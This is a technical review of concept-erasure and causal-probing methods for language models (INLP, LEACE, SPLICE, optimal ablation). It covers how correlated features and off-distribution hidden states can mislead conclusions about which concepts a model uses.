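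The three distances together suggest that INLP's estimates were much too small. For any two changes R and E,

(Euclidean distance)² = (length difference)² + 2|R||E| × (cosine distance).

Putting INLP's scores into this formula gives one length of about 0.8 and another of about 0.1. Most other methods' scores also imply a length of 0.8 to 0.9 for the reference effects, so INLP's estimates were probably about an eighth of the right size. This is only a rough guide, because it treats averages as if they came from a single pair. Feder and colleagues had found that INLP overestimated every effect, so researchers can't correct for its error by assuming that it is always in the same direction.

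Some of INLP's shortfall comes from the test. Abraham and colleagues note that INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of changing a concept to "unknown", but *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which reuses the INLP scores, describes them as covering all directions of change. When changes are counted in both directions, only about 30% of those in the dataset end in "unknown". Another 30% start from "unknown", so a perfect eraser would have nothing to remove and should predict no change. The remaining 40% switch between positive and negative, and removing the concept should produce perhaps half of that effect. Overall, a perfect eraser's estimates would be about half the size of the reference effects, which leaves most of INLP's shortfall unexplained.

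A newly trained classifier might explain more of it. The paper gives INLP the same formula as CausaLM, with a separate classifier for the edited states, but also describes INLP as an intervention on the original model. If Abraham and colleagues trained a new classifier, it could have learned to predict ratings from whatever INLP left behind, as the refitted classifier did with the biographies.

The baselines also receive more information than INLP. Label matching and S-Learner use the new value of the concept and predicted labels for all four aspects. INLP uses neither, so it gives the same estimate whether a good review is rewritten to criticize the food or to leave it out.

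CausaLM did worse than label matching on direction for all four models, although its estimates had been close to the effects of rewriting in Feder and colleagues' own tests. One difference is that Feder and colleagues estimated a concept's average effect over many texts, while CEBaB scores the estimate for each review separately. Abraham and colleagues did not test how well any method estimates average effects, and an eraser that does badly on single reviews could still estimate them well.

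The reference values are imprecise because two people given the same instruction will write different texts. The dataset has two edits each for 176 combinations of review and editing goal, and most of these pairs differ by at most one star in their overall human rating. Changing food from negative to positive had a larger effect, raising BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. But removing a positive remark about noise lowered the rating by only 0.23 stars, so for noise the choice of words may matter more than the concept.

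Later work on CEBaB improved on these scores without erasure. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) found that asking a language model to rewrite reviews gave good estimates, and that a learned form of matching beat the best method in the original comparison.

### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that a benchmark of human edits rewards methods for imitating human editors. They instead generated their texts from explicit causal models, so that changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts the risk of workplace violence; job applicants' personal statements; and posts from people describing their symptoms, which the classifier labels as migraine, sinusitis or influenza.

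In the third dataset the disease determines the symptoms, and some symptoms affect others. Each symptom is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). For someone with migraine, the equation for headache is

H = 0.7 + 0.3L + 0.3N + noise,

rounded and kept between 0 and 2, where L is sensitivity to light and N is nasal congestion. Take a patient with L = 2, N = 0 and noise of 0.3. The sum is 1.6, so the headache is strong. If Toker and colleagues set L to 0 and keep the noise, the sum falls to 1.0 and the headache becomes mild. GPT-4o then writes the post again from the new list of symptoms, with the same outline, the same personal details and no random sampling.

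Toker and colleagues tested five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had been fine-tuned on the task, while GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were given only instructions. They ran LEACE only on the fine-tuned models, and only for disease detection. In the next table, each cell gives the average of the three distances, followed by an order score. To compute the order score, they took two changes to the same text, such as removing fever and removing dizziness. For each disease, they checked whether the estimate correctly predicted which change raised the disease's probability more. Guessing would score about 0.5.

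| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.73 |
| Label matching | 0.43 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.46 |
| LEACE | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.41 |

Every form of matching had a lower error than LEACE, except on T5, where one form had a slightly higher error. The best form finds similar texts with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task, which probably helps explain its very low error when DeBERTa is also the model being tested. LEACE did about as well as having a language model (Gemini) rewrite the texts, the approach that had worked so well on CEBaB.

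LEACE looks a little better at ranking the seven symptoms by their overall effect. It put 12 to 14 of the 21 pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 10 or 11. ConceptSHAP got 4 to 11 pairs right, rewriting got 7 to 13, and the best form of matching in the table's first row got 17 to 19.

The set-up, as described, is a reason to give LEACE's scores little weight. Toker and colleagues report fitting the erasers on hidden states from the final layer but applying them at the embedding layer, before the first layer has processed the text. Symptoms are unlikely to be encoded along the same directions at both points. If the description is accurate, the edits may have left much of the symptom information in place and removed something else. A probe on the edited states would have shown whether this happened, but the paper reports neither such a probe nor a random-direction control.

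### An absent symptom and an erased one

Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to disease detection because they interpret erasing a concept as making it absent. A patient can have no fever, but changing a patient's gender or occupation replaces one value with another, so they consider erasure ill-defined for such concepts.

LEACE moves the class means to the overall average rather than making a symptom absent, so posts about strong dizziness generally move toward absence, but posts with no dizziness move toward mild dizziness. The difference matters to a classifier because the absence of dizziness is evidence against migraine, while missing information about dizziness is no evidence either way.

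Erasing gender is well defined in the same sense as erasing dizziness, since LEACE only has to equalise the class means. But the benchmark has no text to compare the result with, because the nurses state their gender in the interviews and none of the rewritten versions omits it. CEBaB's "unknown" value is closer to what erasure does, and an interview without a question about gender would provide a similar reference. Toker and colleagues could also have tested LEACE on volunteering and professional certificates in the job applications, since an applicant can lack either one.

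Even for symptoms, the comparison includes changes that erasure can't reproduce. Only two of the six possible changes between absent, mild and strong end in "absent", and the paper doesn't describe limiting LEACE's scores to those two.

### What rewriting changes and what erasure changes

A rewritten text affects the model from the first layer on, and it changes everything that follows from the concept. If the rewrite removes a patient's light sensitivity, it may also make the headache milder, and both changes affect the model's diagnosis. An eraser for light sensitivity edits one internal representation of the original text, which still describes a strong headache. The eraser may also miss copies of the concept elsewhere in the model and remove part of whatever correlates with it. The two methods would therefore often disagree even if the experimenter applied both correctly.

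The choice of the erased value can cause disagreement too. Imagine a model that adds one star to a review for good food, takes one away for bad food, and does neither if the review doesn't mention food. Among the reviews that mention food, 75% praise it, and the experimenter fits LEACE on these reviews. The average contribution is then +0.5 stars, and LEACE gives every review that value. For a review that praises the food, erasure lowers the rating by 0.5 stars, deleting the praise lowers it by 1, and turning it into criticism lowers it by 2. All three numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. (An erased state may also match no possible text, in which case the model's response to it is hard to interpret at all.)

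A large error on these benchmarks therefore shows that erasure poorly predicts how a model will respond to a changed text. The error is weaker evidence about whether the model relied on the erased representation.

Someone who only wants to know whether a concept affects a model's output can use the rewritten texts directly. Toker and colleagues did this by summing the absolute changes in the probabilities. They conclude that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts, probably because of their training as assistants. Their figures support this only in part. In the nurse interviews, Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including the nurse's department, so it responded weakly to all of them and not only to the demographic ones. GPT-4o responded to race more than any other model, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.35 to 0.69 for the fine-tuned models.

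Rewriting alone can't show which part of a model carries the effect. To test that, the experimenter can apply the eraser to both versions of a text and measure how much of the difference in output remains, |f_r(x′) − f_r(x)|. If the versions differ only in the concept and the model depends on the erased representation of it, the difference should shrink toward zero. This holds whichever value the eraser leaves behind, so no rewritten text has to match the erased state. Karvonen and Marks took this approach in their hiring experiment. An eraser that ruined the model would also make the outputs equal, so the test needs a check that the model still does its task.

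## When the erased concept is correlated with something else

An eraser also removes information that correlates with the concept. If the model relied on that information and not on the concept, its performance still drops. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model relied on the concept, and the usual controls may not reveal the mistake.

### A model that never uses the concept

Suppose a concept z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and one coordinate of the hidden state, a, always equals z. Another coordinate, b, equals a different property s, which is also +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In 90% of texts, s equals z. The model ignores a and predicts s from the sign of b, which is correct 97.7% of the time.

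When z is +1, b averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and when z is −1, it averages −0.8. The class means are therefore (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), and mean projection removes the direction (1, 0.8), which has a squared length of 1.64. This changes b to

b′ = b − 0.8(a + 0.8b)/1.64 = 0.61b − 0.49a.

| Texts | Share | Average of b′ when s = +1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s equals z | 90% | 0.12 | 97.7% | 65.5% |
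| s differs from z | 10% | 1.10 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| All | 100% | – | 97.7% | 69.0% |

Accuracy falls by almost 29 points, even though the model never used a. LEACE does no better, because it gives b′ = b − 0.8a, which always has the same sign as the value from mean projection.

The experiment passes both standard controls. If the hidden state has 768 coordinates, a random direction hardly overlaps with b, so removing it barely lowers accuracy. Once the experimenter gives the true z back, a retrained output layer can calculate b as (b′ + 0.49z)/0.61, so accuracy recovers fully. These results support only the claim that the model relied on something that predicts z, though the experimenter would conclude that it relied on z itself.

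The mistake is partly one of definition. Belrose and colleagues observe that it is often vague what it means for a model to "use" a concept, and they give a necessary condition that the model's outputs carry information about the concept. This model meets the condition because b predicts z, so the condition can't distinguish a model that uses a from one that uses b.

### Why complete erasure must change correlated information

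No cleverer eraser could leave b alone. Complete linear erasure gives all classes the same mean hidden state, so every coordinate of the edited state has zero covariance with the concept's labels. Let b be any coordinate that the model uses and b′ its value after complete erasure. Then Cov(b′, z) = 0, and therefore

Cov(b − b′, z) = Cov(b, z).

If b covaries with z, the right-hand side is not zero, so b − b′ can't be zero for every text. The eraser has to change b. The same equation also gives the minimum size of the change, because the covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations:

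Var(b − b′) ≥ Cov(b, z)²/Var(z) = ρ² Var(b),

where ρ is the correlation between b and z. In the example the minimum is 0.8² = 0.64, or 51% of the variance of b. LEACE changes b by exactly this amount, and mean projection by 0.73. For a concept with more than two values, the argument applies to each value's yes-or-no label.

The argument shows that b must change, but not that the model's output must get worse. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, accuracy would fall only from nearly 100% to 98%. How much a correlation misleads the experimenter therefore also depends on how much b can change before the later layers make errors.

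### Why probes pick up other features

INLP has a further problem because it finds its directions by training probes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when it doesn't need them. They assume that the hidden state divides neatly into concept features and task features, and that the concept features alone classify every example correctly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Probes trained with logistic loss approach the same boundary if training goes on long enough.)

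By their lemma, the probe will give the task features some weight if those features also separate the examples nearest to the boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly toward the task features moves it further from those examples, and the other examples are far enough away that the tilt doesn't bring it too close to them.

For instance, let p be a concept coordinate and m a task coordinate. The positive examples of the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only p classifies all four correctly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that uses p + m also classifies all four correctly but increases that distance to 1.41, so training selects it. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which changes m to (m − p)/2. This gives 0 and −2 for the positive examples and 0 and 2 for the negative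 ones. A classifier that relied on the sign of m can no longer classify the two examples at 0.

But m has no covariance with the concept in this example. The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection would remove only p. INLP can therefore damage information that a complete eraser could have preserved. Kumar and colleagues also prove that later rounds can't undo the damage from the first, and that enough rounds can destroy all the concept and task features.

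### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help with the task. Erasing the concept from such a classifier should change nothing. They then fitted INLP on data in which the task label and the concept label matched in a fraction κ of the examples. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always match.

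| Data | Task | Concept to erase | Final accuracy with correlated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length | 50% |
| Sentence pairs | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words, such as "never" | about 50% |
| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | under 60% |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | under 60% |

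Guessing gives 50% accuracy on all four tasks, so INLP ruined classifiers that it should not have affected. On the sentence pairs, accuracy did not collapse at κ = 0.5, which is good evidence that the correlation, rather than the number of projections, caused the damage there. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, though it fell faster at higher κ, so repeated projection must explain part of that damage.

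Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the concept. Their set-up may exaggerate the problem, because they trained each probe on real text for only one pass through the data and had already fine-tuned the encoder on the task. The fine-tuning probably made the task label the most prominent feature of the encoder's hidden states, and a briefly trained probe may rely on such a feature more than a fully trained one would.

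The same correlation affects ordinary probing. A probe for negation words on a clean classifier scored about 50% at κ = 0.5, which suggests that linear probes could not find the concept there. Its accuracy rose with κ because it could predict negation from the task features.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences with κ = 0.8, task accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger effect than before erasure. The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. After mean projection, b′ contains −0.49a, so the model's answer depends on a for the first time.

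Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to make a probe fail, as in CausaLM but without a protected concept. This left much of the concept in place and could make a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at around κ, which is how well the task features alone predict the concept, so they could not tell from it whether the concept's own features were gone.

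To measure reliance on a concept in real text, they propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority group, the examples in which the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without negation words. A classifier that relies on the correlation should do badly on them. If A is its accuracy on this group and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

If a clean classifier has 80% accuracy, one with 60% accuracy would score 0.25. On the synthetic sentences, this score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of actually changing sentence length.

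The score is less useful after erasure, because general damage also lowers A. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.375 in the same comparison, even though it uses no information from the input. The score can also stay low when erasure makes the model depend on the concept. In the two-coordinate example, the edited model depends on a and its overall accuracy has fallen to 69%, but ψ is only 0.02 because accuracy on the minority group has risen from 97.7% to almost 100%.

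Kumar and colleagues also recommend checking that a removal method never makes a clean classifier use the concept. LEACE and mean projection both fail this check in the two-coordinate example, though neither trains a probe. The lemma therefore doesn't cover every way correlated data can make an eraser fail.

Canby and colleagues reply that researchers have shown such problems only when testing whether a model can be fine-tuned to use a concept after erasure. Causal probing tests whether an existing model already uses the concept. Their reply is only partly right about Kumar and colleagues, who kept both the encoder and the classifier frozen during erasure in their main experiments. They retrained the classifier only in an additional experiment, which gave similar results. But they had fine-tuned the encoder beforehand, so their tests don't show how much correlations matter in a pretrained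 model that hasn't been trained on the task.

Canby and colleagues also argue that the most serious problems affect removal and not value switching, but their scores don't support this for correlated information. They deliberately kept the natural correlation between the subject's and distractor's grammatical number in the data used to fit the edits. At the last layer, INLP, a removal method, disturbed the distractor's number less than any switching method did. Its low reliability came instead from incomplete removal.

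### A concept subspace that allows for correlation

Requiring an eraser to leave no information about a concept may be too strict when other features predict that concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two verbs: "go", which accounts for 70% of occurrences and is always singular, and "walk", which accounts for the other 30% and is always plural. The hidden state has one coordinate for number and another for the choice of verb. After an eraser removes the number coordinate, the number can still be determined from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. Removing that information requires erasing the verb too.

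Guerner and colleagues therefore define the right subspace (the set of directions to remove) by first breaking the correlation. They split each hidden state h into a part h∥ inside the candidate subspace and a remainder h⊥, and treat the two as independent:

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥).

In effect, they combine the remainder of one hidden state with the concept part of another, chosen at random. The model then predicts the next word from the combined state, and they measure how much information each part carries about that word's number. In the example, "walk" and "go" now both occur in the singular 70% of the time. Knowing the verb therefore no longer helps predict the number, so removing the number coordinate alone counts as complete erasure.

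A subspace is ideal if it meets four conditions:

- erasure: the remainder reveals nothing about the concept
- encapsulation: the subspace reveals everything about the concept that the whole hidden state does
- containment: the subspace reveals nothing else about the next word
- stability: the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word

The concept's values come from the words the model predicts, so these measures don't need a probe.

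Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one direction for each concept. They tested verbal number in English, the gender of adjectives in French, and opinions in CEBaB's restaurant reviews. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "The food was", to each review so that the next word would probably express an opinion. The table gives shares of the concept information in the unedited hidden states.

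| Concept and model | Left in the remainder | In the removed direction alone | In neither part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| Number, Llama 2 | 24% | 55% | 22% |
| French gender, GPT-2 | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| Opinion of ambiance, GPT-2 | 16% | 9% | 75% |

LEACE did fairly well on number. The remainder kept practically all the other information about the next word, so general damage is a less likely explanation when erasing number changes these models' verbs. Correlated features also explain little of what LEACE left behind. When Guerner and colleagues leave the correlation in place, the share left in the remainder is 31% for GPT-2 and 25% for Llama 2, only slightly higher than in the table.

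The results for review sentiment were much less consistent. For ambiance in GPT-2, LEACE removed 84% of the information, but the direction it removed contained only 9%. In other cases the two shares added up to more than 100%, so they are not an exact breakdown. After erasure, the representation typically kept only 60% to 84% of the other information about the next word. This may be because opinions about food, service and ambiance are often correlated, but Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether LEACE falls short because of these correlations or because the concepts are partly non-linear.

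In an earlier version of the paper, Guerner, Svete and colleagues also switched grammatical number in GPT-2 by replacing a hidden state's component along LEACE's direction with the component from a plural context. GPT-2 then preferred the plural verb in about 90% of contexts. The direction was enough to control number, although by their measure it held only about half of the information about number. The same method failed for French gender.

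The definition provides a way to evaluate a subspace but not a practical way to find one. According to the earlier version, direct optimisation is computationally intractable because it requires sums over all possible hidden states.

### Balanced data, protected concepts and paired sentences

The most direct remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which the concept and its correlate are unrelated. In the two-coordinate example, the experimenter could discard eight ninths of the texts in which s equals z. In the remaining texts, b averages zero for both values of z, so mean projection removes only a, and the model's accuracy stays at 97.7%.

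Balancing the labels discards 80% of the data, and it requires the experimenter to know about s and have labels for it. A correlate that nobody has thought of stays in the data. Erasure is also incomplete on ordinary text, where a probe could still predict z from b with 88% accuracy. Balancing may not be enough for INLP, whose probe used m in the four-point example even though m had no correlation with the concept.

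*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) imposes a similar requirement without discarding texts. The concept must be unreadable within each value of the task label. In the two-coordinate example, with s as the task label, b averages 1 whenever s is +1, whatever z is, so only a has to be removed. Ordinary LEACE can make the concept easier to read within a label value, as in the earlier nurse example. Among texts where s is +1, b carries no information about z before the edit, but afterwards a threshold on b′ identifies z about 95% of the time.

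Another approach is to protect the correlated information explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser called SPLICE. It makes the smallest change that satisfies two conditions,

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

where P is the matrix that edits the hidden states, Σ_xz holds their covariances with the concept, and Σ_xy holds their covariances with the label to protect. LEACE has only the first condition. Both erasers remove the same directions, but they move the hidden states to different places.

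Holstege and colleagues prove that this difference disappears if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited states without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLICE, LEACE and mean projection for a two-valued concept then produce the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore help mainly when the later layers stay frozen, as they do in most erasure experiments, or when retraining uses regularisation. They report that SPLICE outperforms other erasers on gender-bias benchmarks, including the biographies.

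Preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model can still use the information, however. If SPLICE protects s in the two-coordinate example, it gives

b′ = (b − 0.8a)/0.36 = 2.78b − 2.22a.

The covariance of b′ with s is 1, as it was before the edit. But b′ has the same sign as after LEACE, so the model's accuracy is still 69%. If other coordinates also carried information about s, SPLICE could use them to repair b and do better. As with balanced data, the experimenter has to know what to protect.

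Using paired sentences makes it unnecessary to list every correlate. If two sentences differ only in the concept, their hidden states should differ only in the features that change with it. In the example, changing z while keeping s fixed changes a by 2 and b only by noise, so the average difference within pairs is (2, 0). Removing that direction leaves b intact. This fits Kumar and colleagues' definition of a concept's own features as those that change when one changes the concept in the text.

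Comparing pairs before any erasure can also expose a false conclusion. The model in the example gives the same answers to both versions of a text, apart from noise, so z has no effect for the eraser to remove. Karvonen and Marks' hiring experiment is convincing partly because they showed that the model's decisions differed between otherwise identical résumés before they erased anything.

Good pairs are easy to write for the number of a noun but hard for many other concepts. Turning a noun into a verb usually changes the word's meaning and its place in the sentence, and making a true statement false usually makes it less probable as text. Kumar and colleagues favor methods based on such pairs, but acknowledge that how well these methods remove a concept depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of it. A direction fitted on a narrow set of pairs may miss part of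 the concept, and the model could then appear not to use the concept when it does.

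## Hidden states that no text produces

An eraser could remove one concept, leave everything correlated with it intact, and still give a misleading result because the edited hidden states are off-distribution, meaning unlike those that real text produces. Performance may then drop because later layers malfunction on these states, not because the information is missing.

### How far erased states are from natural ones

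Suppose singular nouns average 3 along one direction and plural nouns average −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Singular and plural nouns are equally common, and position along this direction is unrelated to the other coordinates. Mean projection and LEACE then move every noun to 0. Only about 0.6% of natural states lie within 0.5 of 0, because it is three standard deviations from either average.

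The gap depends on how clearly the model separates the two values. If the averages were 0.5 and −0.5, 34% of natural states would lie within 0.5 of zero, and an erased state would look ordinary. Erasure is therefore most likely to produce unusual states for the concepts that linear probes detect most accurately.

The random-direction control doesn't reproduce this problem. Along a random direction, natural states usually form a single cluster, so setting them all to the average puts them where natural states are most common.

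The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how strange its result is. Belrose and colleagues compare LEACE with mean projection in an example where the first coordinate and the label are each +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The natural states are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Mean projection moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which both occur naturally. LEACE's mean squared change is half as large, but it moves them to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which never occur naturally.

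But the natural states are not neutral. A later layer could compute the label by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. After mean projection, it would get −1 for (1, 0) and +1 for (−1, 0), a definite label that is wrong half the time. After LEACE, it would get 0 for every state.

The same dilemma arises whenever natural states form separate clusters. In the noun example, an eraser could keep every state natural by moving them all to 3 instead of 0. No probe could then tell from this direction whether a noun was singular or plural, but every noun would look singular.

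### A noun without a number

Every noun in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so no sentence contains a noun with its number erased. This makes the result of erasure hard to check. If an experimenter switches "boy" to plural in the model's hidden state, the model should treat it like "boys", but no sentence shows how the model should respond when the number is erased.

Some sentences, such as "The sheep slept", don't show whether the noun is singular or plural. The hidden state of "sheep" might be a natural counterpart to an erased state, but only if the model represents uncertainty about number as a point midway between singular and plural. The state might instead lean toward one value, or encode uncertainty along a different direction. An experimenter could test this by comparing natural states of "sheep" with erased states of "boy".

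It is also debatable what a model should predict from a hidden state without number information. If 70% of subjects are singular, a model with no information about a particular subject should assign a 70% probability to its being singular, but Canby and colleagues set 50% as the target for erasure.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes erasure in a way that doesn't require the erased state to match any sentence. It compares erasure to an intervention that breaks the link between a variable and a system while leaving the system's other mechanisms intact. The experiment then tests what the model would do if information about number could not influence it. This is a good answer to the objection that an erased state has no meaning, but it assumes that the other mechanisms stay intact, which is false if the strange state makes later layers malfunction.

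*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) avoids this problem by editing the text instead of the hidden states. But this method can only switch a word between singular and plural, so it can't test what happens when grammatical number is missing.

### How a strange state can cause a false positive

Let a be a noun's position along the direction in the first example, about 3 for singular nouns and −3 for plural ones. Suppose that a later layer has three neurons that use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The model combines their outputs into a signal

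u = ReLU(a + 1) − 2 ReLU(a) + ReLU(a − 1).

| | Singular, a = 3 | Plural, a = −3 | Erased, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a − 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal u | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The signal is 0 for about 98% of natural states and never distinguishes singular from plural, but after erasure it is 1 for every noun. If u lowers the score of the correct next word, erasing number will make the model's predictions worse even though the model doesn't use number.

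The usual controls could miss this. Removing a random direction does little harm because it hardly changes a. In the gold-label control, if u shifts every final hidden state by the same amount, the retrained output layer can cancel the shift without using the labels. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that restoring the labels had repaired the damage. Retraining the output layer without the labels would expose the mistake.

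Hidden states that no text produces seem to affect real language models. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a unigram predictor, which missing information alone can't explain.

### What to put in place of a removed value

Researchers face a similar choice when they ablate a neuron or an attention head, because they have to replace its output with something. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write that the replacement can lower performance by removing information about the input, which they call deletion, or by adding information, which they call spoofing. The added information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the model's internal state and produce activations that never occurred in training.

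To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage,

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's normal prediction for input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. They find the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a*, the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Like a*, these replacements carry no information about the input, so any loss beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

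Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. They also tried replacing it with the same component's output on the prompt with different names, which keeps most of the context. The table compares each method with the optimal constant for the median component, and shows how closely the method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from changing the names.

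| Replacement | Loss from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with changed names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average value | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from the prompt with changed names | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the loss from using the average, and almost nine tenths of the loss from using zero. Values from random prompts did more damage than the average, even though they came from real text. A replacement can therefore come from real text and still do harm because it doesn't fit the rest of the input.

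These figures are for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so they don't show how much spoofing occurs when an eraser removes one direction. But Li and Janson's definition also covers directions, and an experimenter could set each erased component to its optimal constant instead of zero or the average. In the three-neuron example, any value at least 1 away from zero would be optimal. Performance would then stay the same, correctly indicating that the model doesn't use number.

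A drop that remains with the optimal constant would be better evidence of reliance than a drop from an ordinary eraser. It would not be proof, because every available value may convey something to the model, as Li and Janson acknowledge. For example, if most subjects in a test are singular, the optimal constant would probably convey "singular".

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often other edits produce unnatural states, and when this matters. They first proved that activation patching of individual coordinates can produce such states. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r, with one state at (r, 0) from the center and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives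 (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and so outside the disc.

More generally, they prove that every exchange of coordinates stays inside a convex region (one without dents or gaps) only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. For any other convex region, some patches will fall outside it, but the proof doesn't show how many. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random patches fall outside it.

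The proof doesn't apply to erasure, because setting one coordinate of any state in the disc to the center's value gives another point in the disc. Erasure produces unnatural states mainly because of gaps between classes, as in the noun example, rather than the shape of a single class.

Grant and colleagues then tested three ways of editing language models' hidden states. They added differences between class means to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replaced that model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) on another Llama-based model. For each edit, they calculated the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the edited states would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural states for all three edits, even though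 the autoencoder is trained to reproduce each state rather than change it.

A hidden state that no text produces can be harmless. If a layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, then adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. The same applies to a longer stretch of the model if adding v never changes its output. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a vector that doesn't change the final answer may still change the steps that lead to it.

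The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the model that natural states never activate but edited ones do. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, and three ReLU neurons. The model answers A if any of the neurons is active. The third neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), and it is 0 for all four natural states:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

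Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B states makes the model answer A for both. But the first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third neuron, so the model gives the expected answer through a pathway it never uses for a natural A.

Mean projection, by contrast, leaves the third neuron inactive on the same four states. The second B state still becomes an A, but through the first neuron, which is also active for one of the natural A states.

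We can expect this difference more generally because a ReLU neuron's input is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. At a point between two natural states, the input therefore lies between its values for those states. If an erased state lies between natural ones, every ReLU neuron that receives it directly stays within its natural range, and only the combination of their values can be new. (Real models usually rescale the hidden state first, so this holds only approximately.) In the three-neuron example, each value is ordinary but the combination is rare. Such a combination could cause neurons in later layers to leave their natural ranges.

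An unnatural state can also have effects that a test misses. In an extension of the example, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gives a third, wrong answer that would not occur without the edit. An eraser that seems harmless on one set of sentences may likewise cause failures on another.

To make edited states more natural, Grant and colleagues train the edit with a penalty that keeps each one close to the average of natural states with the intended values. With a small penalty, DAS stayed as accurate while its edited states moved closer to natural ones. The method suits switching a value, because the intended value occurs in real text, but not erasing number, because there are no natural nouns without number whose states could be averaged.

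### Pathways planted in language models

A real model's hidden pathways are unknown, so researchers can't easily check whether a method detects them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

ReLU(d·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, d is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of d·x for any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every unedited prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes d·x above b activates it, and its output can then change the answer.

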